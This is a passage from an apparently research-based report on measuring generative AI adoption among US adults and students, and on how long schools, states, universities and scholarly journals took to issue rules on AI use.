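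Even the reworded question may undercount AI use. The European Union's survey shows firms a list of eight AI technologies and asks whether they use any of them for any purpose. In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. If the same ratio held in the United States, about 34 per cent of firms there would have been using AI in early 2025, twice the share recorded with the reworded question later that year.

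Workers also report more AI use when a survey lists specific tasks. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* reports that 55 per cent of US workers said in March 2026 that they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks, compared with the 38 per cent of employed adults who use chatbots for work in Pew's survey. But 30 per cent of the workers the Census Bureau counted as users had not used AI at all in the previous week, so weekly use at work was about 38 or 39 per cent. This is close to the 35 per cent that the Real-Time Population Survey found in November 2025, though perhaps partly by chance, because the Census Bureau's definition of AI also covers voice recognition and machine learning in general.

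### People, households and firms

Some figures conflict because they measure different things. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) opens with the claim that 57 per cent of Americans have used AI tools. The June 2025 Census Bureau survey behind that figure counted adults who said someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. A retired couple who had never used AI would both count if their teenage grandson lived with them and used ChatGPT for homework.

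The choice of unit matters even more for businesses. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18 per cent of firms used AI, about 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and about 78 per cent of the workforce was employed at a firm that used AI. The last figure comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta sends to executives.

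A hypothetical economy shows how all three can be right. Suppose it has nine firms with 10 workers each and one firm with 910. Only the large firm uses AI, and a third of its workers use it. Then 10 per cent of firms use AI, 91 per cent of workers have an employer that does, and 30 per cent of workers use it. Employment in the United States is also concentrated in large firms. According to Allen's figures, firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9 per cent of all firms but employ 56 per cent of the workforce.

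Allen thinks such differences in what the surveys count are the main reason the figures differ. A later Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), casts some doubt on this. It weights the Bureau's own survey by employment and finds that 32 per cent of the workforce is at firms using AI. The executives' 78 per cent is also a share of the workforce, for nearly the same months, so most of the gap has other causes. Allen mentions some possible ones. People answering the Census Bureau may think it is asking only about substantial use, and about a tenth of them say they do not know. Executives know more about their firms, but may feel pressure to say that they are using AI.

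### Why the 2024 figure went up after publication

Bick and colleagues raised their rate for August 2024 from 39.4 to 44.6 per cent because of an experiment they ran a year later.

Until August 2025, the survey asked only people who said they had heard of generative AI whether they used it. That month, the researchers randomly split respondents into two groups, according to the appendix to Bick and colleagues. One group got the questions in the old order, and the other was asked directly about use. People in the second group who said they didn't use it then got a list of possible reasons, including that they had never heard of it. In the first group 79.6 per cent had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4 per cent in the second. Among people who had heard of it, about the same share used it in both groups.

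The old question order therefore missed some users. Bick and colleagues suspect that some respondents said they hadn't heard of AI because they guessed, correctly, that they would then be asked fewer questions. If the share of users among people who have heard of AI stays the same, correcting the awareness rate from 79.6 to 88.4 per cent raises measured adoption by a factor of about 1.11, from 39.4 to just under 44 per cent, which is most of the way to the new figure. The actual correction gave more weight to users within groups defined by age, sex, education and employment, and added 5 to 6 percentage points to adoption in the 2024 surveys.

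The correction for 2024 assumes that people dodged the question as often that year as in 2025. Bick and colleagues defend this by noting that the share who said they had heard of generative AI was almost the same in both years, at 79.4 and 79.6 per cent. But actual awareness probably rose. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who had heard at least a little about chatbots went from 72 per cent in August 2024 to 87 per cent in February 2026. If awareness rose while the share reporting it stayed flat, dodging became more common, and the correction for 2024 is somewhat too large.

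Bick and colleagues made the correction in an October 2025 revision, which also raised their estimate of weekly use at work in late 2024 from 23 to 27 per cent of workers. Older versions still circulate. A writer who takes 39.4 per cent from one of them and 61.8 per cent from the current series would find growth of 22 percentage points in less than two years, but using the corrected series for both dates gives 17. The revision also raises AI's adoption rate relative to those of the internet and the computer, because Bick and colleagues' first comparison used the lower rate.

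### Volunteers and random samples

The Real-Time Population Survey's opt-in panel excludes people who never go online and may include too many who enjoy being online. Pew and SSRS use probability panels and interview some members by telephone. Weighting can correct an opt-in panel only for traits that the researchers measure. Bick and colleagues match their sample to official statistics on 295 categories of age, income, occupation and similar traits, but none of these categories covers interest in technology.

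The panel used by Bick and colleagues may over-represent people who are keen on AI. They compared their respondents' university subjects with those in a large government survey, and the most over-represented group was computing, mathematics and statistics. Graduates in those subjects are presumably keener on AI than other people of the same age, income and education.

The effect on the overall rate seems small, however. Pew's random sample, excluding older people, comes within two percentage points of the opt-in survey. Equitable Growth's working paper also reports a close match for ChatGPT use in 2024 with a survey that recruited from a random sample of addresses and included people without internet access. A second commercial online panel put ChatGPT use at 34.1 per cent in December 2024, close to the 32.3 per cent in the Real-Time Population Survey a little earlier, but this agreement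 is weak evidence because two online panels can have the same fault.

Random sampling does not guarantee agreement either. Pew, SSRS and Ipsos all use probability panels, but in early 2026 their figures differed from one another at least as much as Pew's differed from the opt-in survey's.

### Embarrassment and forgetting

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, tested for it by asking 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. About 60 per cent said they used AI themselves, but they estimated that about 90 per cent of their peers did. Since the students are one another's peers, the two figures should be about the same. According to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*, the researchers then asked other undergraduates to explain the gap,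 and most cited shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work.

The students may also be wrong about one another. KQED, an American public broadcaster, notes that the gap could come from students under-reporting their own use, overestimating that of others, or both. Heavy users talk about AI, and students who never use it are easy to overlook. The second survey doesn't settle this, because it collected students' explanations for the gap, not evidence of their actual use. The true rate among these students is probably between 60 and 90 per cent.

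*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits paid participants for research. The study asked some of 2,500 workers directly whether they had ever used AI to help with a Prolific study, and 11 per cent said yes. The others took a list experiment, which hides each person's answer. Each respondent sees a list of statements and reports only how many are true. One random group sees an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the groups' average counts gives the share of people for whom it is true. This method gave 14 per cent. The difference from 11 could easily be chance, so there is little sign that embarrassment kept people from admitting AI use when asked directly.

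In a separate group of 408 weekly ChatGPT users who shared their chat histories, 68 per cent had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. About 63 per cent of the workers in the survey were weekly ChatGPT users. If they behaved like the 408, at least 43 per cent of all the workers had used it on a study, three or four times as many as said they had.

Forgetting is a more likely explanation than shame. The 408 workers had completed an average of about 1,750 studies each and had used AI for help with 1 per cent of them. Few people would remember asking ChatGPT about one question in one study two years ago. Forgetting is a problem for any measure of whether people have ever used AI, because it requires them to remember a single occasion. It should affect measures of weekly use much less.

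### Use that people do not recognise

In Gottfried and colleagues' report, 60 per cent of adults said they read AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10 per cent were not sure. Only 49 per cent said they used chatbots. At least 11 per cent of adults therefore read AI summaries but did not say they used chatbots. The 60 per cent figure may matter more to a newspaper that is losing readers to search summaries.

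Questions about "AI" in general are less reliable. Pew asked people in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, how often they interacted with AI, and 28 per cent said several times a day or more. The figure was 27 per cent in August 2024 and 36 per cent in February 2026. Chatbots went from almost no users to about half of adults over that period, but answers to this question barely changed in the first two years. Respondents were presumably thinking of voice assistants, recommendations and spam filters, or guessing.

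### Answers written by machines

AI can also answer the surveys that measure its use. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program that takes online surveys while posing as a person with a consistent age, background and set of opinions. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 standard checks for inattentive or automated respondents, according to the abstract in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). Westwood called this a potentially existential threat to online surveys and advised researchers to rethink their reliance on panels that anyone can join.

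Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood showed that such a program can exist, not that many are in use. To earn money on a real panel, such a program would also need an account with a believable history and would have to evade the platform's checks on devices and behaviour. They disclose that one of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

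Measurements so far support the critics. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study of 13 survey suppliers. The study found signs of automated text in fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 of them, and in about 16 per cent of those from the thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and provided the detection tool, which Westwood objects that outsiders cannot test. Sehgal and colleagues' figure of 1 per cent for people who consulted a chatbot comes from chat records, not a detector, and did not rise in over three years. But it applies only to Prolific, and Bick and colleagues recruit elsewhere.

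If machines supply 1 per cent of a survey's answers and always say that they use AI, a true adoption rate of 57.5 per cent will be reported as 57.9 per cent, an error that an ordinary survey can tolerate. If they supply 16 per cent, as on Mechanical Turk, a true rate of 50 per cent will be reported as 58 per cent, which is too large an error.

Human fraud may be the larger problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes networks of people who trade accounts and tips for getting into paid surveys, often in countries the survey was not meant to cover. The Real-Time Population Survey has two questions, one about AI use at work and one about use outside it, and someone who clicks at random will answer yes to at least one three times out of four. If a tenth of respondents clicked at random, a true rate of 50 per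 cent would be measured as 52.5 per cent. Qualtrics, the company that runs the panel, removes about 10 per cent of responses as suspicious, which should catch many of the fraudulent ones but also suggests how common they are.

### Checking surveys against records

Records of people's behavior avoid the errors that embarrassment, forgetting and confusing questions cause in surveys, but they have their own gaps. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* uses 2021 to 2024 browsing data from more than 200,000 US households. These households let the company Comscore install tracking software in exchange for benefits such as free programs, so they too are volunteers who are willing to be tracked.

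The data leave out phones, so they can't confirm that half of adults use chatbots. They do show, as the surveys do, that younger and richer households took up ChatGPT faster. The gap between these households and others widened up to the end of 2024. In SSRS's survey of May 2026, 71 per cent of adults with household incomes of $100,000 or more used AI weekly, compared with 63 per cent of those with lower incomes.

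Chat logs are more detailed but cover only people who use the product. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT conversations therefore can't give an adoption rate, but it can be used to check what people use chatbots for. Equitable Growth's paper compared the work tasks people reported in the Real-Time Population Survey with those researchers inferred from ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot logs. The correlations between the four sources were all below 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement.

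The logs are probably the weaker source on this point. The software classifies conversations by their text, usually without information about the user's occupation. It put more than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations under editing documents, a task that the government's database assigns to occupations with only 2.4 per cent of workers. A lawyer who asks for help with a contract is drafting a legal document, but the conversation looks like editing. The sources agree on broader questions. Writing is the most common activity in both the survey and the ChatGPT logs, and OpenAI reports that 69 per cent of messages in the consumer version are unrelated to work, which fits the higher rates of private use in every survey.

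### A billion users

The largest numbers come from the companies. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported in October that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a monthly count is always at least as high as a weekly one. If 60 people open an app every week and another 40 open it only once in a month, ten in each of the four weeks, the app has 100 monthly users but 70 weekly users. Gemini's weekly count, which Google did not publish with the monthly figure, must therefore be lower than its monthly count, and ChatGPT's lead is larger than the difference between the two reported figures.

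Companies usually count accounts or devices rather than people. Someone with a work account and a private one may be counted twice, and a family that shares an account may be counted once. Companies also decide which products to include. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reported 950 million monthly users for the Gemini app and more than a billion for AI Mode, a chatbot-like feature of Google's search engine. Many people must use both, so adding the figures would count them twice, and either figure could be cited as the number of people using Google's AI.

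OpenAI has not always said what period its user counts cover. Earlier in 2026 it counted more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. CTV News quotes a later OpenAI statement announcing "more than one billion active users", which does not say whether they were active weekly or monthly. The Information (2026) reported in late July that ChatGPT was still approaching a billion weekly users, seven months after OpenAI had hoped to reach that number. Growth from there to 1.2 billion by the end of September would be very fast, so the later figure may include other products.

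These totals cover the whole world, so they cannot settle the disagreement between American surveys. There are about 270 million adults in the United States. If 31 per cent of them used ChatGPT weekly, as Ipsos found in March, that would be 84 million people, or 9 per cent of the 900 million users that OpenAI reported at about that time. SSRS's 36 per cent would be 97 million, or 11 per cent. Both shares are believable, so a real test of the surveys would require a count for the United States alone.

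### What holds under every estimate

In all four surveys, about half of American adults or somewhat more used AI in early 2026. Young adults used it much more than older ones, and more people used it privately than at work. Adoption also rose in every series that covers several years, including Pew's ChatGPT figures, where a change in wording should have lowered the last figure.

The date by which most adults were using chatbots is less certain. For working-age adults, the estimate of the second quarter of 2025 comes from the Real-Time Population Survey alone. If that survey's rates are five percentage points too high, the date moves to the last quarter of 2025, about three years after ChatGPT's release instead of two and a half. Pew found that just under half of adults of all ages were using chatbots as late as February 2026. A six-month delay would not change how chatbots rank against the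 computer and the internet, which both took years longer to reach a majority. But it could easily change whether a school or regulator acted before or after half of the people it was concerned with were using chatbots.

Two claims each depend on a single source and should carry little weight. The first is the 13-point jump in spring 2026, which appears only in SSRS's figures and may be partly due to search summaries and a longer list of products. The second is Pew's finding that a quarter of adults use chatbots daily, which is three times the share implied by Ipsos's poll for near-daily use.

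## How long did schools and universities take to issue rules?

American schools first reacted to ChatGPT by blocking it, within weeks of its release. Written guidance took longer. The first two states published theirs in 2023, and more than half had by April 2025, 28 months after the release. Laws requiring school districts to have rules came later still, and most states have not passed one. By Ohio's July 2026 deadline for such rules, most American teenagers were probably already using AI for schoolwork.

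### Bans within weeks

The Los Angeles school district blocked ChatGPT on its networks and devices on 12 December 2022, twelve days after its release. New York City, which has the country's largest school system, did the same in early January 2023. Districts can impose such blocks quickly because they need only a decision by the officials who control the internet filter. The blocks achieve little, since pupils can still use ChatGPT on their own phones and at home. In May 2023 New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, lifted the city's block and conceded that fear had led the city to overlook the technology's potential.

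Nearly three more years passed before New York City Public Schools (2026) released a "first iteration" of guidance on 24 March 2026, almost 40 months after ChatGPT's release. The Star's *In NYC classes, teachers can use AI to plan* (2026) calls this the first major step towards ground rules. Teachers could use AI to get ideas for lessons but not to grade work or decide on discipline.

New York City changed course again that autumn. In *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), the Mayor's Office announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade, when they are about 14. It covers nearly 600,000 children, or two-thirds of enrolment. According to Taitt, in *No AI until high school*, the March guidance had set no limits by grade, and in July the city had told principals to stop buying software until the new policy was ready. The city announced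 the moratorium eight days before the start of term, and Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) noted that it was still unclear which tools the ban covered.

New York therefore took five weeks to respond if one counts the block, 40 months if one counts the guidance, and 45 months if one counts the moratorium. *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026) reports that Los Angeles has also reimposed restrictions on pupils' use of AI. The main worry in 2022 was cheating, but the new restrictions owe more to parents' concern that children rely too much on technology of every kind.

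### From two states to 37

In the United States, about 13,000 local districts run schools under the supervision of the 50 states, and no national ministry makes rules for them. By November 2023, only California and Oregon had published AI guidance for their districts. West Virginia became the third in January 2024 (Klein, 2024, *Districts Are Hungry for AI Guidance. Here’s How One State Crafted It*).

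The number then grew quickly. *How States Are Responding to the Rise of AI in Education* (McCann, 2025) counted at least 28 states by April 2025. *What States Get Wrong In Their AI Education Guidance* (Boser and Hensley, 2026) counted 34 states and Puerto Rico in January 2026. The latest count, by the education news site Chalkbeat (2026), is at least 37 states and the District of Columbia in September 2026.

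These counts come from trackers that disagree. Ballotpedia's *AI guidance issued by state departments of education* lists 27 states for August 2025, one fewer than McCann had found four months earlier. The difference is partly due to whose guidance each tracker counts. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American politics, collects documents from state education departments. The Education Commission of the States, a policy organisation for which McCann did her research, also lists documents by other bodies, including Arizona's guidance, from an institute at Northern Arizona University, and Michigan's, from a non-profit that runs online courses. Ballotpedia lists neither, but it does include Colorado's guidance, which a non-profit published, so it does not apply its own definition strictly. It also asks readers to report missing documents, so omissions may explain some of the difference.

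Counting states this way gives an adoption curve that can be compared with the public's. At least 56 per cent of states had guidance in April 2025, at about the time the share of working-age Americans using generative AI passed half. By September 2026 at least 74 per cent of states had guidance, while adult use was 61 per cent in August, according to Harvard University's tracker. States hardly lagged behind adults by this comparison, but the guidance is not binding, and students, whose adoption rate matters most to schools, took up AI faster than adults did.

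### Why states advise instead of ordering

*States and AI* (Harrison and Dusseault, 2026), from the Center on Reinventing Public Education (CRPE) at Arizona State University, examined 20 states that acted early and found that 16 had issued guidance, none of it binding.

For a second CRPE study, *Leading Through Uncertainty*, Harrison, Pangelinan and Dusseault (2026) sent a survey to education agencies in 55 states and territories in November 2025 and received 29 responses from 28 of them. Of the 29 respondents, 27 said that their state had set out a vision for AI in schools or planned to, but only 7 of the 28 states and territories had issued binding regulations or policies for districts, or planned to.

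Even that quarter is probably too high for the country as a whole. The officials who answered chose to take part and were already working on AI, and Harrison and her colleagues warn that their findings may overstate how much states are doing. If none of the 27 places that did not reply had any such plans, the share would be 7 of 55, or 13 per cent. The survey also counted issued and planned rules together, so its results don't reveal how many states had already issued rules.

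Officials gave several reasons for issuing advice rather than rules. One is local control, the American tradition of leaving decisions about schools to elected local boards. Many state agencies can't tell districts what to do unless the legislature gives them that power, and one official told the researchers that "we can only offer suggestions at the state level". Another reason is a shortage of staff. Few agencies have anyone who works only on AI, so the job usually falls to people who already handle digital learning or computer science.

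Some officials also prefer guidance because they can change it. "In six months, everything that I'm saying now could be obsolete," one said. North Carolina first published guidance in January 2024, and Harrison and Dusseault counted 20 updates over the following two years, roughly one every five weeks. A legislature that meets for a few months a year could not have matched that pace. A law written in early 2023 might have dealt with a website that answered typed questions, and would have needed rewriting once chatbots were built into the search engines and word processors pupils use every day.

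The drawback is that teachers have to keep up with the changes too. A teacher who read North Carolina's document in the summer of 2024 could not assume it was unchanged at Christmas. Voluntary guidance also mainly helps districts with the staff to act on it, and Harrison and colleagues expect this to widen the gap between rich and poor districts. Frequent revision seems to suit advice about particular products, but not the basic rules on what counts as cheating, which pupils need to remember.

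Delay was sometimes intentional rather than a sign of inattention. One agency leader described "a deliberate wait", during which the agency asked schools what they needed before it wrote anything.

### Ohio makes a policy compulsory

In the summer of 2025, about 31 months after ChatGPT's release, Ohio's legislature used the state budget to require every public school district to adopt a policy on AI. Andrew Brenner, chair of the state senate's education committee, told the Dayton Daily News that students and teachers were already using AI and needed to do so ethically. The law did not require schools to use AI, according to Axios' *Ohio schools must set AI policies by mid-2026* (2025).

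The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce first had to write a model policy by the end of 2025, and it released the policy on 30 December (Ohio Department of Education and Workforce, 2025). Districts could adopt the model as written or adapt it. *AI Model Policy for Ohio Districts and Schools* gives their deadline as 1 July 2026, 43 months after ChatGPT's release.

The law required districts to have a policy but left most of its content to them. The model policy has few specifics, according to GovTech, and Chris Woolard, a senior official at the department, said he fully expected to revise it. Some districts, including Franklin, Tipp City and Northmont, had adopted policies before the law required it. The deadline prompted others to start. In Columbus the school system's technology chief led the drafting of a local policy, which Tech & Learning's *Ohio Is The First State To Mandate School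 Districts Have A Formal* presented as an example for districts elsewhere. When the school year began in August, WHIO-TV reported that some districts near Dayton had prepared at length. Each district in central Ohio was carrying out the requirement in its own way, according to *How are central Ohio school districts implementing the state's AI policy requirement?* (Haq, 2026). Two neighbouring districts could therefore both comply with the law and give pupils opposite answers about whether they may use a chatbot to outline an essay.

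Tennessee required schools to adopt AI policies before Ohio did, although several news outlets called Ohio the first state to do so. A 2024 Tennessee law required school boards, charter schools and public universities to adopt policies on AI in teaching and assignments. School boards and charter schools also had to tell the state how they would enforce their policies. In 2025, Arkansas passed a broader law that covers all public bodies, including school districts.

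FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) covered 71 bills on AI in the classroom in 27 states, 11 of which had become law by 10 June 2026. The new laws in Idaho, Maryland, Oklahoma and Virginia require districts to adopt AI policies, bringing the number of states with this requirement to at least seven. Oklahoma's districts have until the 2027–28 school year to do so, nearly five years after ChatGPT's release.

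Other counts are higher because they include other kinds of law. *Which States Require Schools to Have AI Policies?* (Bushweller, 2025), a tracker last updated in November 2026, lists at least 11 states with a "comprehensive policy" on AI in schools. Chalkbeat counts at least 13 with laws about AI in education, but most often these laws require someone else to write guidance. In Illinois, for example, the legislature ordered the state board of education to publish guidance by 1 July 2026, and the state superintendent submitted *Statewide Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Sanders, 2026) the day before. The guidance is not binding on schools. It is 400 pages long and leaves the decisions to district leaders, according to Chalkbeat's *How should schools use AI?* (2026).

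Some states have required school districts to write AI rules before giving them guidance on what to include. Tennessee and Idaho both require their districts to have a policy, but neither is among the 35 states that the Education Commission of the States listed in April 2026 as having guidance.

### How many students were already using AI

RAND, an American research organisation, found that the share of students who used AI for homework rose from 48 per cent in May 2025 to 62 per cent in December. The December survey had 1,214 respondents, so a change of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. The survey included college students, who use AI more than schoolchildren do. By the end of the year, 46 per cent of middle-school pupils (aged roughly 11 to 14) and 63 per cent of high-school pupils said they used AI for homework.

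The economists Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes found a steeper rise at Middlebury College, a small, selective college in Vermont, where the share of students using AI grew from 9.4 per cent before spring 2023 to 82.7 per cent by autumn 2024. The figures rely on students' memories of when they started, and an elite college is not typical. Even so, they suggest that most students could have taken up AI in the time a university spent two academic years writing a new conduct code.

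The early figures are lower for teenagers in general. The Pew Research Center found that 13 per cent had used ChatGPT for schoolwork by autumn 2023. A 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children and technology, found that 70 per cent of teenagers used AI for schoolwork.

| Date | Months since release | What institutions had done | Students using AI for schoolwork |
|---|---|---|---|
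| January 2023 | 1 | New York and Los Angeles had blocked ChatGPT | 9% at Middlebury |
| Autumn 2023 | 10–12 | Two states had guidance | 13% of teenagers (ChatGPT only, ever-use) |
| Spring 2025 | 28–29 | At least 28 states had guidance | 48% of students |
| Winter 2025–26 | 36–37 | 34 states had guidance; Ohio had a model policy | 62% of students |
| Summer 2026 | 43–45 | Ohio's deadline had passed; 37 states had guidance | 70% of teenagers |

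The last column gives a rough adoption at response for each stage, but it mixes populations and kinds of use, so it is not a single diffusion curve. The first bans came when few students had formed a habit of using AI, and the first state guidance came when perhaps one teenager in eight had used ChatGPT for school. The typical state published its guidance between the stages in the second and third rows, while use was rising steeply. Ohio's deadline came when about two-thirds of students were using AI. National use rose 14 percentage points in the seven months of 2025 when Ohio was passing its law and writing the model policy.

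### A rule on paper and a rule people know

A policy can exist for a long time before the people it covers hear about it. When RAND surveyed American schools during the 2024–25 school year, groups further from the district office reported less AI policy and training. About 45 per cent of principals said their school or district had a policy or guidance on AI, while 34 per cent of teachers said there was one on AI and academic integrity. About 35 per cent of district leaders said they provided training in AI for students, but more than 80 per cent of students said no teacher had explicitly taught them how to use it for schoolwork.

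These answers can be consistent with each other. The questions differ slightly, and a district's policy may cover software purchases and the protection of pupils' data, which most teachers never handle. A district leader who has set up a course at one high school can truthfully report training students, though most of the district's students will never take it. The answers also depend on when people are asked. If a school board adopts a policy in June and sends it to principals, and half of them discuss it with their staff in September, the district's technology chief could report a policy from June, but half the teachers would still say in October that they had never seen one.

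Teachers' accounts suggest this is common. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) cites a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, which found that 85 per cent of teachers had used AI in 2024–25 but only about half had received any training or information about it at school. The 85 per cent may be too high, since NASBE's *How State Policy Can Help Teachers Use AI Well* cites a Gallup survey which found that nearly two-thirds of teachers had used AI that year.

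Even teachers who know the guidance may not find what they need in it. Chalkbeat reviewed the states' documents and found that many gave academic integrity a page or a few paragraphs, and gave more space to AI literacy and ways for teachers to save time. Paige Wyatt, a former English teacher, told the site that she had paid for detection software herself because nobody at her school could tell her how to stop pupils from copying AI text. More than a third of states advise schools not to rely on such software alone, because it wrongly flags genuine student writing, but few of them offer much of an alternative.

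They may have nothing better to offer. Justin Reich, who studies education at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Chalkbeat that "there's no evidence-based policy" for schools to adopt. The same problem came up in Manassas City, Virginia, where a school board member proposed adding AI misuse to the code of conduct, with penalties up to expulsion. Her colleagues voted the proposal down in July 2026. One of them, a teacher, objected that it would burden teachers without giving them a way to identify AI-written work. Acting faster would not have solved that problem, and an unenforceable rule might have been worse than having no rule.

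### Universities

A university can act faster than a state because it makes its own rules and disciplines its own students. Most universities already had rules against submitting someone else's work, which they could apply to chatbots without a vote. Sciences Po in Paris banned undisclosed use of ChatGPT in January 2023, two months after the chatbot's release. The University of Hong Kong imposed a temporary ban in February and replaced it with a policy that allowed AI from the following academic year. In July, the Russell Group, which represents 24 leading British universities, published joint principles that committed its members to teaching students to use AI well.

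Prominent universities were not typical. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, surveyed more than 450 schools and universities in May 2023 and found that fewer than a tenth had a policy or formal guidance on generative AI (13 per cent of universities and 7 per cent of schools). In 2025 it surveyed about 400 members of its academic networks in some 90 countries, and 19 per cent said their institution had a formal policy, while another 42 per cent said one was being developed. The two surveys used different samples and definitions, so the rise from 13 to 19 per cent may mean little. But if the later survey is roughly right, most universities still had no finished policy more than two years after ChatGPT's release, when most of their students were probably using it.

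### Did central systems move faster?

England and Japan, which have national education ministries, acted sooner than the United States, where local control may have slowed the response. England's Department for Education published a statement on generative AI on 29 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. That spring, the body that represents the United Kingdom's main exam boards told schools to treat undeclared AI text in coursework as malpractice. Malpractice already carried penalties, which can include losing marks or a whole qualification, so England had an enforceable rule for exam coursework within about half a year of ChatGPT's release.

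Japan's education ministry issued provisional guidelines on 4 July 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, and urged particular caution with younger children. It replaced them with a second version in December 2024. Like England's statement, the guidelines are advice, and individual schools decide how to apply them.

The advantage of a central system is that a ministry's first document reaches every school in the country at once. In the United States, schools in Oregon had state guidance in 2023, while 13 states still had none in September 2026. But comparing England's four months with the 28 months that passed before most American states had acted exaggerates the difference, because it compares one decision with the midpoint of 50 separate ones. The US Department of Education published a report on AI in teaching in May 2023, between the English and Japanese documents. The department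 could not make the states follow it, but the English and Japanese ministries did not make their advice compulsory either.

Australia's states run their own schools, and several blocked ChatGPT in them at the start of 2023. Even so, the states' education ministers and the federal government agreed on a joint framework for generative AI late that year, about a year after ChatGPT's release.

Centralised systems were not always faster, and China is the clearest example. Its education authorities are highly centralised, but national guidelines on generative AI in schools did not appear until May 2025, 29 months after ChatGPT's release. However, OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, and Chinese companies opened their own chatbots to the general public only at the end of August 2023. Counting from then, the response took about 20 months. The guidelines were stricter than the English and Japanese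 ones. They bar primary-school pupils from using open-ended text generators on their own, an age-based limit that New York City did not adopt until 16 months later.

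## How long did publishers take, and did their rules change what authors did?

Scholarly journals had binding rules on chatbots within two months of ChatGPT's release, whereas Ohio gave its school districts until the forty-third month to adopt a policy. The journals' speed had less effect than one might expect, because researchers' use of chatbots for writing still grew and few disclosed it in print.

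### Eight weeks to a rule

Soon after ChatGPT's release, some papers listed it as a co-author, and editors had to decide whether a program could be an author. The World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) published its recommendations on 20 January 2023, 51 days after the release. WAME's *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts* rejects chatbots as authors because an author has to approve the final version, answer for the work and, in most countries, be a legal person.

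*Nature* followed on 24 January. Its publisher, Springer Nature, would not accept a language model as an author and required researchers who used one to document it in the paper. Two days later, *Science* adopted a much stricter rule. Its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, announced in the editorial *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author* (2023) that text generated by ChatGPT or any other AI tool "cannot be used in the work". Breaking the rule would be scientific misconduct, on a par with plagiarism. Elsevier took a position similar to Springer Nature's, and the two companies together publish about 5,800 journals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT can’t be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say*.

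These rules were early by both measures of lateness, because adoption was close to zero when publishers issued them. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale found almost no AI-written text in manuscripts at ten cancer journals from before ChatGPT. The amount began to rise steeply only in the first quarter of 2023.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, did not add a section on AI until May 2023. The European Medical Writers Association's notice of the change, *ICMJE Recommendations Update (May 2023)* (2023), is dated 20 May. According to American Nurse, the new section said that journals should ask authors whether they had used AI, and that authors who had should describe how in both the cover letter and the manuscript.

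*Science* kept its ban for less than ten months. On 16 November 2023 it published new guidelines that allowed AI as a writing aid, reversing what the publisher called its "very restrictive stance", EdCentral reported. Under the revised policy, authors may use AI writing tools if they declare the version and the prompt, but reviewers may not use language models at all, according to *AI in Publishing* by Vinson and Kmec, two of the journal's editors. AI-generated images still need the editors' permission, which they give mainly for papers about AI itself, Times Higher Education reports in *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*. The original ban would have been hard to enforce. Thorp's January editorial mentioned a test in which academic reviewers caught only 63 per cent of abstracts ChatGPT had written.

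Editors could move this fast because hardly anyone else had to agree. An editor-in-chief can change a journal's terms by publishing an editorial, without legislation or public consultation, and researchers who want to publish there have to accept the new terms. *Science* also had an older rule to build on, since its authors had for years signed a licence certifying that their work was "original". When the first version of the new rule proved too strict, the same few people could replace it.

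### From the leading journals to the rest

As with universities, the best-known journals were not typical. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a 2023 count in which 87 per cent of 100 highly ranked journals had guidance on generative AI, but only 24 per cent of the 100 largest publishers did.

The largest count is *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, by He and Bu (2025), two information scientists at Peking University. It covers 5,114 journals in the top quarter of their subjects by citations. In January 2025, 26 months after ChatGPT's release, about 70 per cent had a policy on authors' use of AI. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. He and Bu found no policy at the other 1,529 journals. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure, bringing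 the share with a policy to roughly 85 per cent.

Lower-ranked journals are somewhat less likely to have rules. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence (GAI) usage guidelines for scholarly publishing*, compared 200 top medical journals with a random sample of 140 others, and found that 95.0 per cent of the top journals and 86.7 per cent of the others had AI guidelines for authors. Far fewer in either group gave any advice on using AI to analyse or interpret data (32.5 per cent of the top journals and 16.7 per cent of the others), although mistakes there could do more harm than poor wording.

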